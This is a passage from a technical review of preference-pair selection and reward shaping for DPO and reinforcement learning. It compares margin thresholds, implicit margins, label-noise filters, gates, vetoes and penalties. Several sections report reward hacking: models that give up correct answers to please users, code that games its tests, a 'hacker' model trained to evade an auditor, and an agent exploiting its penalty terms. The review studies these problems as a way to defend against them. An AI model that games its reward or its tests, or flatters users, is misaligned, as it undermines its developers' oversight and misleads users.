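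GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, scored all the candidates, supplied the opposing answers and judged the final comparison. Preference leakage could therefore have raised all five win rates. It might also have slightly favored the higher margins, since GPT-4o's responses were chosen in about 30% of pairs at margins of 1 and 2 and in 35% to 38% at the higher margins.

### Choosing pairs by their place in the score distribution

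In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of data constant. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, a trained reward model. For each prompt, they computed the mean score μ and standard deviation σ, and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs of these seven and trained four models on each dataset with DPO, producing 84 policies.

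Pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairing the responses at μ + 2σ and μ + σ gave only 34.6%.

The last figure is the clearest evidence in these experiments that close pairs make poor training data. But the rejected response in that pair scores higher than about 84% of the samples, so the policy learns to make a good response less likely. The poor results could come from the small gap, the quality of the rejected response, or both. Xiao and colleagues report that pairs with small gaps did badly in general, which suggests the gap itself has some effect.

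The widest pairs may do worse than slightly narrower ones because the worst of 200 responses is often so bad that the policy learns little by avoiding it. The training losses fit this account. They were lowest for the highest-against-lowest pairs, which suggests the policy could easily tell the two responses apart, yet the resulting models were not the best. A less likely explanation is that the most extreme scores contain the most extreme errors, as the noise model predicts. The highest-scoring response should then be a worse choice than the one at μ + 2σ, but the paper found both suitable as chosen responses. It located the problem in the rejected response, where μ − 2σ worked better than the minimum.

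This problem should be much smaller for recipes that sample four or five responses. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of four is only about 1.0 below. The highest-against-lowest pairs in LLM-jp-4 are therefore usually closer in score than the best pairs in this experiment.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler rule for large samples, which pairs the highest-scoring response overall, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring of five random responses, as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although in a normal distribution it averages μ − 1.2σ. With 400 samples per prompt, the rule gave a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring of all. But an earlier study had reached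 48.2% with ordinary DPO and five samples per prompt, so sampling 80 times as many responses gained less than a point on this measure.

Their experiment compares ways to choose a pair within a prompt, so it does not test a margin threshold. Every prompt supplies a pair, even if its 200 responses are almost equally good, whereas a threshold would drop such a prompt. ArmoRM also gives finely graded scores. A prompted judge with a 10-point scale would produce many ties and could not locate a response at μ − 2σ among only four.

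### The case for small implicit margins

Some researchers recommend selecting pairs with a small implicit margin, which is different from the score margin. In 2024, the main reason was to reduce the need for human labels. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied which pairs were worth labeling. They gave a Llama-3-8B model an initial round of DPO and sampled eight responses to each new prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. For each prompt, they then labeled either the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. They used a fixed reward model, PairRM, in place of human annotators and treated its labels as correct.

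Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked best and training on those with the largest worked worst, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the final model. The same order held with one random pair per prompt, ranked by margin across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse.

This fits the DPO gradient, which gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. The policy's order matched PairRM's label 61% to 63% of the time on the pairs with the largest margins, but only 54% to 55% of the time on those with the smallest, so the labels on the smallest-margin pairs contained a lot of new information.

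In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) applied the idea to data that already had labels. They computed implicit margins with a separate model trained with DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
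|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each difference is about as large as the sampling error of a single evaluation, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any one result. The random 10% also came within 1.3 points of the full dataset every time, and beat it on Skywork. Most of the reduction in data therefore doesn't depend on the selection method.

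Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument does not match their procedure. They argue that pairs with an implicit margin near zero have the largest gradients, and they set negative margins aside as undesirable. But the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ keeps rising as the margin $m$ falls below zero, and they rank pairs by the signed margin. Their method therefore first selects the pairs that the separate model orders most strongly against the label. If that model orders at least 10% of the pairs against their labels, every selected pair is one of these. The gradient argument also applies to the policy being trained, whose implicit margins are all zero at the first update. A margin from another model can only be a rough guide to which pairs will be hard for the policy.

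### Do the two kinds of advice conflict?

A large score margin is evidence that the label is right, and a small or negative implicit margin that the policy has not yet learned the labeled preference. A pair can have both, so the two pieces of advice are compatible in principle. The table shows what each combination suggests if the judge's errors are mostly random.

| | Policy agrees strongly with the label | Policy has no clear preference | Policy disagrees strongly with the label |
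|---|---|---|---|
| Large score margin | label probably right, little left to learn | label probably right, a lot to learn | label probably right, the most to learn |
| Small score margin | little effect either way | label close to a coin flip | label may well be wrong |

This suggests applying the threshold to the judge's scores first, then prioritizing the remaining pairs with small implicit margins. None of these experiments tested that combination. It also would not protect against a consistent judge bias, because a strong preference for length could produce both a large score margin and a strong disagreement with the policy on the same pair.

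Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that implicit margins and score margins are only loosely connected. Even on the pairs with the largest implicit margins, the policy ranked the two responses in the opposite order from the label more than a third of the time. The two margins would be harder to combine if pairs with small implicit margins nearly always had small score margins too.

A first round of DPO also poses a practical problem, because the policy has no implicit margins to rank yet. Yang and colleagues used a policy from an earlier round, and Qi and colleagues used a different model. A team running a single round would need one or the other.

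Papers conflict, however, on how to treat pairs with negative implicit margins. Qi and colleagues train on them first. *When Data is the Algorithm* got better policies by dropping pairs whose labels a second model disagreed with. The better approach should depend on how many labels are wrong. Suppose the model used for selection orders 70% of pairs correctly, and its errors are independent of the labeling errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, only 11% of the pairs on which the model disagrees with the label are mislabeled, and most of the rest are useful corrections. The mislabeled share rises to 37% if 20% of the labels are wrong, and to 61% if 40% are wrong.

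### Filters on deliberately corrupted labels

Jia, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) tested filters at known error rates in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on UltraFeedback, either with the original labels or with 20% or 40% of the pairs corrupted. In a corrupted pair, the response labeled "chosen" was a rejected response to a different prompt, and the one labeled "rejected" was a chosen response to a different prompt.

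One filter removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins, which are the pairs that Qi and colleagues would select first. Another, called DTV-Loo, dropped a pair from an update if its gradient pointed against the average gradient of the other pairs in the same large batch. The table shows how often the final model ordered new, uncorrupted pairs correctly, averaged over five training runs.

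| Pairs removed | Original labels | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random 10% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| 10% with the lowest implicit margins | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| Pairs with opposing gradients (DTV-Loo) | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

Removing the pairs with the lowest implicit margins helped in every condition, and the gain grew from 2.6 points with the original labels to 5.6 points with 40% of labels corrupted, which fits the calculation above. DTV-Loo did better, although its lead in final accuracy over the implicit-margin filter was statistically significant only at 40% corruption. Removing more pairs at random did not help, so the benefit came from which pairs the filters removed.

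The gain with the original labels appears to contradict Qi and colleagues, who also used UltraFeedback, but the two papers measured different outcomes. Jia and colleagues measured how well a model predicts preference labels, while Qi and colleagues measured how often its responses win. Dropping the hardest pairs could make a model better at predicting typical labels without improving its responses. Jia and colleagues' results on other benchmarks are consistent with this. The filters made almost no difference on two tests of instruction following. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can recognize the better response. On its instruction-following part, the model trained with 40% corrupted labels and no filter scored 56.4%, compared with 45.6% for DTV-Loo. The unfiltered model scored only 49.4% with the original labels, so this benchmark is a poor measure of the damage from corruption.

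The corruption is also easier to detect than most judge errors. Both responses in a corrupted pair answer the wrong prompt, whereas a judge typically errs when comparing two plausible answers of similar quality. Because the corrupted pairs were a random minority, their gradients tended to oppose those of the majority. If a judge favored length throughout the data, most pairs would share the bias, and DTV-Loo could remove the pairs that correct it. None of the filters used the score margin, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold on the judge's scores would have removed the same pairs.

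### Why one margin does not suit every dataset

A margin can also be part of the loss. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, replaces the implicit margin with the difference in average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and subtracts a target margin γ. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated why γ is hard to set by training a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on pairs with small gaps and on pairs with large gaps. Raising γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2% on the small-gap pairs but raised it from 30.2% to 31.5% on the large-gap pairs.

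This contrast is hard to interpret because β also differed, at 2 for the small-gap pairs and 10 for the large-gap pairs. The policy has to reach a target gap of γ/β. At γ = 6, the target was 3 for the small-gap pairs and 0.6 for the large-gap pairs. A target of 3 would make a typical token in the chosen response about 20 times as likely as one in the rejected response. Part of the collapse may therefore come from this extreme target instead of the type of data.

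Fan and colleagues replace β and γ with a single margin, ξ. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the new gap is

$$g = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is roughly $(\xi - g)^2$ until the gap reaches ξ, and almost flat after that. If $a_w$ is −1.0 and $a_l$ is −1.5, the gap is 0.2. With ξ = 0.35, the pair continues to influence training until $a_l$ falls to about −2.1, assuming $a_w$ stays the same.

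ξ is a high percentile of the gaps computed before training. It is the 95th percentile for datasets labeled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for datasets labeled by a weaker one. Across four datasets, ξ ranged from 0.28 to 0.90, and the method beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. The wrong percentile can greatly lower the win rate. On one Llama 3 dataset, the 95th percentile gave a win rate of 57.5%, while the 99.9th gave 19.2%, below the model's 24.0% before training. On the Mistral dataset, the 99.9th percentile did better, with 33.2% compared with 29.3% for the 95th.

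A percentile adapts to the scale of the data, but someone still has to choose the percentile, and the gaps alone do not determine which one to use. Fan and colleagues used two datasets for the same Llama model, one labeled by a strong reward model and the other by a weaker one. Before training, the two datasets had almost the same distribution of gaps, with 95th percentiles of 0.35 and 0.33, but the rule sets ξ to 0.35 for one and 0.90 for the other only because different reward models labeled them.

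These margins come from the policy's probabilities, so their values can't be used to choose a threshold for a judge's scores. A value that suits one dataset may not suit another, as with the thresholds in published recipes.

The two Llama datasets also show how much the reward model matters. Ordinary DPO, with no added margin, reached 40.2% with the weaker reward model's labels and 51.9% with the stronger one's. Fan and colleagues describe the reward model as the main difference between the datasets. The 11.7-point gain is several times larger than the gain from replacing SimPO's margin with ξ.

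## Training experiments that vary gates and penalties

Most experiments that change a gate or a penalty and then retrain the model use reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues instead used DPO to train models to explain exam answers. They built their preference pairs with two composite rewards, one gated and one ungated.

### A gated and an ungated reward in DPO

Both rewards combine the same two measures. The first, $S$, is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the explanation logically implies the correct answer. The second, $V$, is a 7-billion-parameter judge's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ungated reward averages them and the gated one multiplies them:

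$$H_{\text{add}} = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,V, \qquad H_{\text{gate}} = \big(0.7\,S \times 0.3\,V - \text{length penalty}\big) \times \mathbb{I}[C \ge 0.5].$$

$C$ is coverage, which measures how much of the correct answer's text appears in the explanation. The chosen explanation must pass this gate.

The team sampled three explanations for each of 500 questions and kept pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.05. That threshold is much stricter for the gated reward, which cannot exceed 0.21. If the judge rates two explanations 3 out of 5, $V$ is 0.5 for both. A difference of 0.1 in $S$ is then enough to keep the pair under the ungated reward, but the gated reward requires a difference of about 0.48. The gated reward yielded between a quarter and a half as many pairs as the ungated reward from the same explanations. The gate rejected about 40% of the explanations, and the multiplication pushed many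 of the remaining pairs below the threshold.

Comparing the two rewards therefore means changing the gate, the formula, the length penalty, the effective threshold and the amount of data at once. The results don't clearly favor either reward. The model trained with the gated reward had the higher average $S$ in seven of 11 comparisons on held-out questions. The differences ranged from 7.7 points in favor of the ungated reward to 6.7 points in favor of the gated one. The average difference is 0.9 points in favor of the gated reward, although the paper gives 1.5. Two of the gated results also appear twice. Each test set had 100 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

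The gate also failed to raise coverage, which it was checking. Averaged over the same 11 comparisons, coverage was 0.6 points lower with the gate than without it. Gemma 4, which the team trained only with the gated reward, ended with lower coverage than before DPO in four of five subjects. This can happen because explanations with coverage of 0.55 and 0.95 both pass the gate, and after that only $S$, $V$ and length decide which is chosen. A developer who wants coverage to keep rising has to include it in the score as well.

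Bao and colleagues argue that combining two measures matters more than how one combines them. Their results for Qwen3-8B on one biology course give this claim little support:

| Training | Average $S$ on test questions |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.196 |
| Then DPO on $S$ alone | 0.142 |
| Then DPO on $V$ alone | 0.137 |
| Then DPO on the ungated reward (two runs) | 0.139, 0.141 |
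| Then DPO on the gated reward (two runs) | 0.182, 0.186 |

The ungated combination did no better than $S$ alone, contrary to the paper's text. Every DPO run, including the one that selected pairs by $S$ alone, scored below the model it started from. With Llama 2 13B on the same course, DPO with the ungated reward raised the average from 0.056 to 0.321, but an earlier run that used only the judge's rating had already reached 0.291, achieving almost nine-tenths of that gain.

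Across three models and five subjects, the chosen recipes raised $S$ in 11 of 15 cases. The same classifier scored both the training pairs and the test answers, a risk the team acknowledges. As an outside check, GPT-4o-mini compared explanations in two sets of 100 pairs. It preferred the trained Qwen model's explanations to those of its fine-tuned predecessor in 95 pairs, and its own explanations to the trained model's in 95. The paper treats the first result as a success and attributes the second to a bias toward length. GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing could also explain the second result. Neither result isolates the effect of the gate.

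### Hard and soft gates in reinforcement learning

A hard gate gives a failed attempt no credit for its other qualities, while a soft gate gives it some. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared the two on mathematical proofs. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each proof was correct and rated its reasoning $p$ from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, the reward was

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if the proof is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

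Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO on 105 problems, each with two easier questions that lead up to a proof. During training, the prompt included expert solutions to the two easier questions. The test used 46 new problems without these solutions.

| Gate | Credit for the reasoning in a wrong proof | Accuracy | Equivalent number of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | none | 45.7% | 21 |
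| Soft | partial | 41.3% | 19 |
| None | full | 39.1% | 18 |

The rewards rank as expected, but the gaps between them are two and three problems, and the three training runs with the hard gate differed by two problems among themselves. Tu and colleagues also tried eight other hard-gated rewards, changing the 0.6 and the 4 in the formula, and these averaged 41.6%, about the same as the soft gate. The table therefore compares the best of nine hard-gated rewards with one result for each alternative.

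The experiment is still useful for preference training because GRPO sampled only two proofs per problem, so only the order of their rewards mattered. A correct proof receives at least 0.7. If the ungated reward adds the two parts, a wrong proof receives at most 0.4. In that case, a correct proof ranks above a wrong one with or without the gate, and two correct proofs keep the same order.

The hard gate changes how training treats a pair of wrong proofs. With the gate, the two proofs tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Without it, the proof with the better-looking reasoning gets the same reinforcement as a correct proof that beats a wrong one. In preference-training terms, the experiment tests whether to include pairs of wrong responses ranked by a judge's opinion of their reasoning. The result is weak evidence against including them.

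Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, found a much larger difference, measured without a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs that select items to maximize total value while obeying rules, such as never including an item without its prerequisite. Solution quality made up 70% of the reward, and the rest came from checks on format and on whether the code worked. The hard gate set the quality part to zero if the solution broke any rule, while the soft gate deducted a fixed amount for each violation.

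| Gate | Valid solutions | Average shortfall from the best known value, invalid solutions counted as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Soft | 57.4% | 43.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. Nearly all of the soft gate's shortfall comes from invalid solutions. Excluding them, the average shortfall is below 2% for both gates, so the soft gate's programs searched about as well as the other gate's but broke the rules far more often. Missing prerequisites were the most common violation.

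Under a soft gate, a solution that breaks a rule can score higher than one that follows it, because the rules limit the quality score. Suppose a valid solution has a quality score of 0.6, and ignoring one prerequisite raises it to 0.9. If the deduction is 0.2, the invalid solution scores 0.7 and beats the valid one. In DPO, the invalid solution would then become the chosen response. A deduction of 0.4 would prevent this, but the developer would have to know in advance how much a violation can raise the quality score.

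The deficit may be a different size in other setups, because Massoudi and colleagues' recipe was sensitive to other choices too. Changing only how they scaled the quality score lowered the share of valid solutions to 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs.

### When almost nothing passes

The best argument for a soft gate is that a hard one provides no training signal when every sample for a prompt fails. How often that happens depends on the pass rate and the number of samples per prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one sample passes, assuming samples pass independently.

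| Pass rate | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | more than 99% |
| 50% | 94% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

Massoudi and colleagues sampled 64 programs per prompt, and about 36% of them were valid early in training. At least one program was valid in 86% of groups, so the hard gate rarely left the policy without a valid program to learn from. Their result shows that a hard gate works well when valid attempts are common, but not whether it works when they are rare.

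The other 14% of groups show why the average pass rate can be misleading. If every program had a 36% chance of being valid, a group of 64 would essentially never lack a valid one. The failures must have been concentrated in certain prompts or stages of training. A developer should therefore count the prompts with no passing sample rather than rely on the overall rate.

Preference training usually runs into this problem sooner, because recipes such as LLM-jp-4's sample only four responses per prompt. One remedy is to draw more samples for prompts where every response failed. Another is to take the chosen response from a teacher, as Cai and colleagues did with verified answers.

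A developer can also give partial credit without softening the gate. In Massoudi and colleagues' reward, the gate covers only solution quality. Separate structural terms give credit for correct syntax and output format even when a program breaks a rule, so the policy can improve before it produces anything valid. These terms also penalize programs that just sort items by value, a shortcut the original model tended to produce. When the team removed the structural terms, the share of valid solutions fell to 74.8% on average and varied widely between runs.

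Partial credit of this kind ranks failed attempts by progress that a program can check. The ungated reward in Tu and colleagues' experiment ranked them by how convincing a judge found their reasoning, which a policy can improve without getting closer to a correct proof. This suggests pairing two failed attempts in preference data only when one passes a check that the other fails, such as whether the code runs, though neither team tested that rule.

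### Does a gate have to be smooth?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives a different reason to avoid hard gates. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The first reward summed answer correctness, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

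Verma then made the other four terms depend on correctness. Let $f$ be the answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $a$ be the sum of the other terms. The new reward is

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When $f$ is 0, the other terms count for nothing. Their weight rises to 0.31 at $f = 0.5$ and 0.73 at $f = 1$. In Verma's ablations, the version without the gate kept training but performed worse.

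The book recommends a smooth gate over a hard one partly so that the reward "stays differentiable". Policy-gradient methods don't need this. They use the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

in which the gradient acts on the policy's log-probability and the reward is only a number that multiplies it. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 works as well as a smooth one, and so does the output of a unit test. DPO doesn't differentiate the critic's score either, because that score never enters its loss. Differentiability matters for methods that send gradients back through the reward model itself, which some image-generation methods do.

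Verma's other argument for smoothness is sound. A graded gate distinguishes an answer that is nearly right from one that is far off, while a hard gate gives both zero. The graded gate also reduces the effect of small scoring errors near the cutoff. With Bao and colleagues' hard gate, an explanation with coverage of 0.49 gets zero and one with 0.51 gets its full score.

Both benefits come from the graded correctness score rather than the shape of the curve. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, Verma's gate takes only two values, 0 and 0.73, so it is a hard gate with a different weight. Since $f$ also appears outside the gate, a nearly correct answer would still earn partial credit even if a hard gate controlled the other terms.

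### Vetoes

A developer who discovers that a policy is exploiting its reward can build a detector for the exploit, but must then decide how the detector should affect the score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested two options in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on a human-preference score and two checklists of what each prompt asks for. The trained model added garbled text that nobody had requested and drifted toward photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style.

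In one version, the team added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as another term, with the same weight as the others. In the other, a detected fault vetoed the preference score:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the image's preference score relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image loses any above-average preference score, and a clean image gains nothing for being clean. The detectors applied only to prompts on which the habit would be a fault, since realism is fine when the user asks for a photograph.

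The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's images to the original model's on 1,000 prompts. The columns are for two preference models.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Veto, applied to every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |

Adding the detectors to the reward did serious damage. One likely cause is that passing the detectors becomes a goal in itself, which Ban and colleagues designed the veto to avoid. However, they ran each configuration only once and tested only one weight for the added term, so a smaller weight might have done less harm.

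The veto was much better than the added term but no better than leaving the detectors out. The model trained with the veto won more often because of clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, while the one trained without it won more often on composition and style. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%.

Only the difference between two scores matters in a preference pair, so a bonus for clean images has the same effect as an equal deduction for faulty ones. But adding the detector to the reward produces different pairs from using it as a veto. For example, suppose two images are both half a standard deviation below average on preference, and one has garbled text. Adding the detector to the reward gives the clean image a higher score, so it becomes the chosen one. The veto leaves both scores at −0.5, so they tie and produce no pair.

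The veto also doesn't guarantee that a faulty image loses. A faulty image with a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, which is still higher than a clean image's −0.8. A developer who never wants a faulty output chosen would need a separate rule, like the one Bao and colleagues used.

### Gates that are too severe

A detector can also report a probability, which lets the developer set how severely to act on it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained such a detector in a contest between two models. One, the "hacker", learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model while escaping detection. The other, the "auditor", learned to recognize the hacker's responses from the reward model's internal activity. The team then trained a new policy with the reward

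$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the gate with ordinary reinforcement learning and with retraining the reward model on the same hacker's responses.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Summary length, tokens | Code that games its tests |
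|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor gate | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The gate cut it almost to its starting level while keeping helpfulness close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved (78.6 against 79.2). A penalty for drifting from the original model did worse on both, with 53.8% sycophancy and a helpfulness score of 70.1. This penalty applies to all responses, while the auditor mostly affects suspicious ones.

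Beigi and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2 for sycophancy and length, and γ = 3 for code. Higher values reduced hacking further but began to suppress good answers. Both effects follow from the auditor's average confidence, which was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploitative ones. The table shows how much of its reward a response would keep at each of these confidence levels.

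| Severity γ | Genuine response (0.89) | Exploitative response (0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 21% |
| 2 | 79% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | less than 0.1% |

Going from 1 to 2 removes most of an exploit's remaining reward. Going from 3 to 5 removes almost nothing more from exploits but lowers the genuine response's reward by another 14 points.

The gate can change which of two genuine responses is preferred, because the auditor is more confident about some than others and a higher γ gives those differences more weight. If all genuine responses lost the same share of their reward, preference pairs would change only where the gap fell below the threshold. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.88, and another has 0.88 and 0.92. The first wins at γ = 1, by 0.84 to 0.81, but loses narrowly at γ = 2. In Beigi and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between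 the original and gated rewards of genuine responses was only 0.58 to 0.75, so the gate often changed their order.

For DPO, a developer could use the auditor only to bar suspicious responses from being chosen, and use the original reward to rank the rest. This would preserve the order of the genuine responses that pass, but it would impose a hard cutoff. This approach would also avoid multiplying rewards by confidence. Many reward models produce negative rewards, and multiplying one by a low confidence would raise an exploitative response's score.

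### Length penalties

A subtracted length penalty can reward a loss of accuracy in cases where a multiplied one would not. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly with long answers and 52% with much shorter ones. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each long answer, switching to short answers raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.52. If the penalty instead reduces the reward for each long answer by 10%, the same switch lowers the average from 0.54 to 0.52.

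*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* bases its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, on this kind of multiplication. When answers are either right or wrong, multiplying is the same as gating the penalty on correctness.

The equivalence no longer holds when rewards are graded. The table shows which of two answers is chosen if the longer one loses either 0.1 or 10% of its score.

| Quality of the longer and shorter answer | Subtract 0.1 | Reduce by 10% |
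|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | longer | longer |
| 0 and 0 | shorter | tie |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | shorter | shorter |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | shorter | longer |

In the third row, the worse answer scores higher under both penalties because it is shorter. A multiplicative penalty therefore doesn't stop a policy from trading quality for brevity when a judge gives partial credit, since a 10% discount can still outweigh a quality difference of up to 10%. Ranking answers by a product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so for preference pairs, multiplying by a penalty is equivalent to subtracting one from the log score.

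A developer can guard against this by applying the length penalty only when the gap between two answers' quality scores is smaller than the judge's usual error. This rule is awkward in reinforcement learning because each response needs its own score, but it fits preference training, which already compares two responses.

Answers can become shorter after training even without a length penalty, so shorter answers alone do not show that a penalty worked. Bao and colleagues' ungated reward has no length term, yet with Llama 2 the average time to generate an explanation fell from 19.9 seconds to 5.9. The fine-tuned model had often repeated itself before DPO, which seems to have reduced the repetition. With Gemma 4 and the gated reward, which includes a length penalty, the time fell only from 6.3 seconds to 4.8. To measure the penalty's effect, a team would have to train with and without it on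 otherwise identical scores.

### Charging an agent for tool calls

Verma trained a search agent with a reward that combined the F1 score with four extra terms, one of which was a penalty for tool calls. When Verma removed all four terms, the agent made many redundant searches without answering more questions correctly, and training collapsed by about step 600. Verma also tried removing only the tool-call penalty but paused that run at about step 250, so it isn't clear how much of the excess searching the penalty had prevented.

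The first reward, which added all the terms, may have had the opposite problem. Verma describes the agent as searching a lot to collect easy points, but the logs show about one query per question at step 1,000, when accuracy had already fallen. That pattern fits an agent that was avoiding the penalties for tool calls and repeated searches. The reward subtracted these penalties whether or not the answer was right, so a wrong answer reached with fewer tool calls scored higher than a wrong answer reached through more thorough searching.

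The gated reward removes that incentive, because two completely wrong answers tie regardless of how many searches the agent made. In preference training, these ties avoid teaching the agent to give up early on hard questions, but they also teach it nothing about wasteful searching on questions it always gets wrong.

A strict limit on steps can do more harm than a penalty on them. Verma's agent at first had too few turns to finish questions that require several searches. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points, which Verma attributes to the extra turns letting the agent use an ability it already had. If a critic treated searches over such a limit as invalid, every successful long search would score zero, and the preference data would contain no examples of the behavior those questions require.
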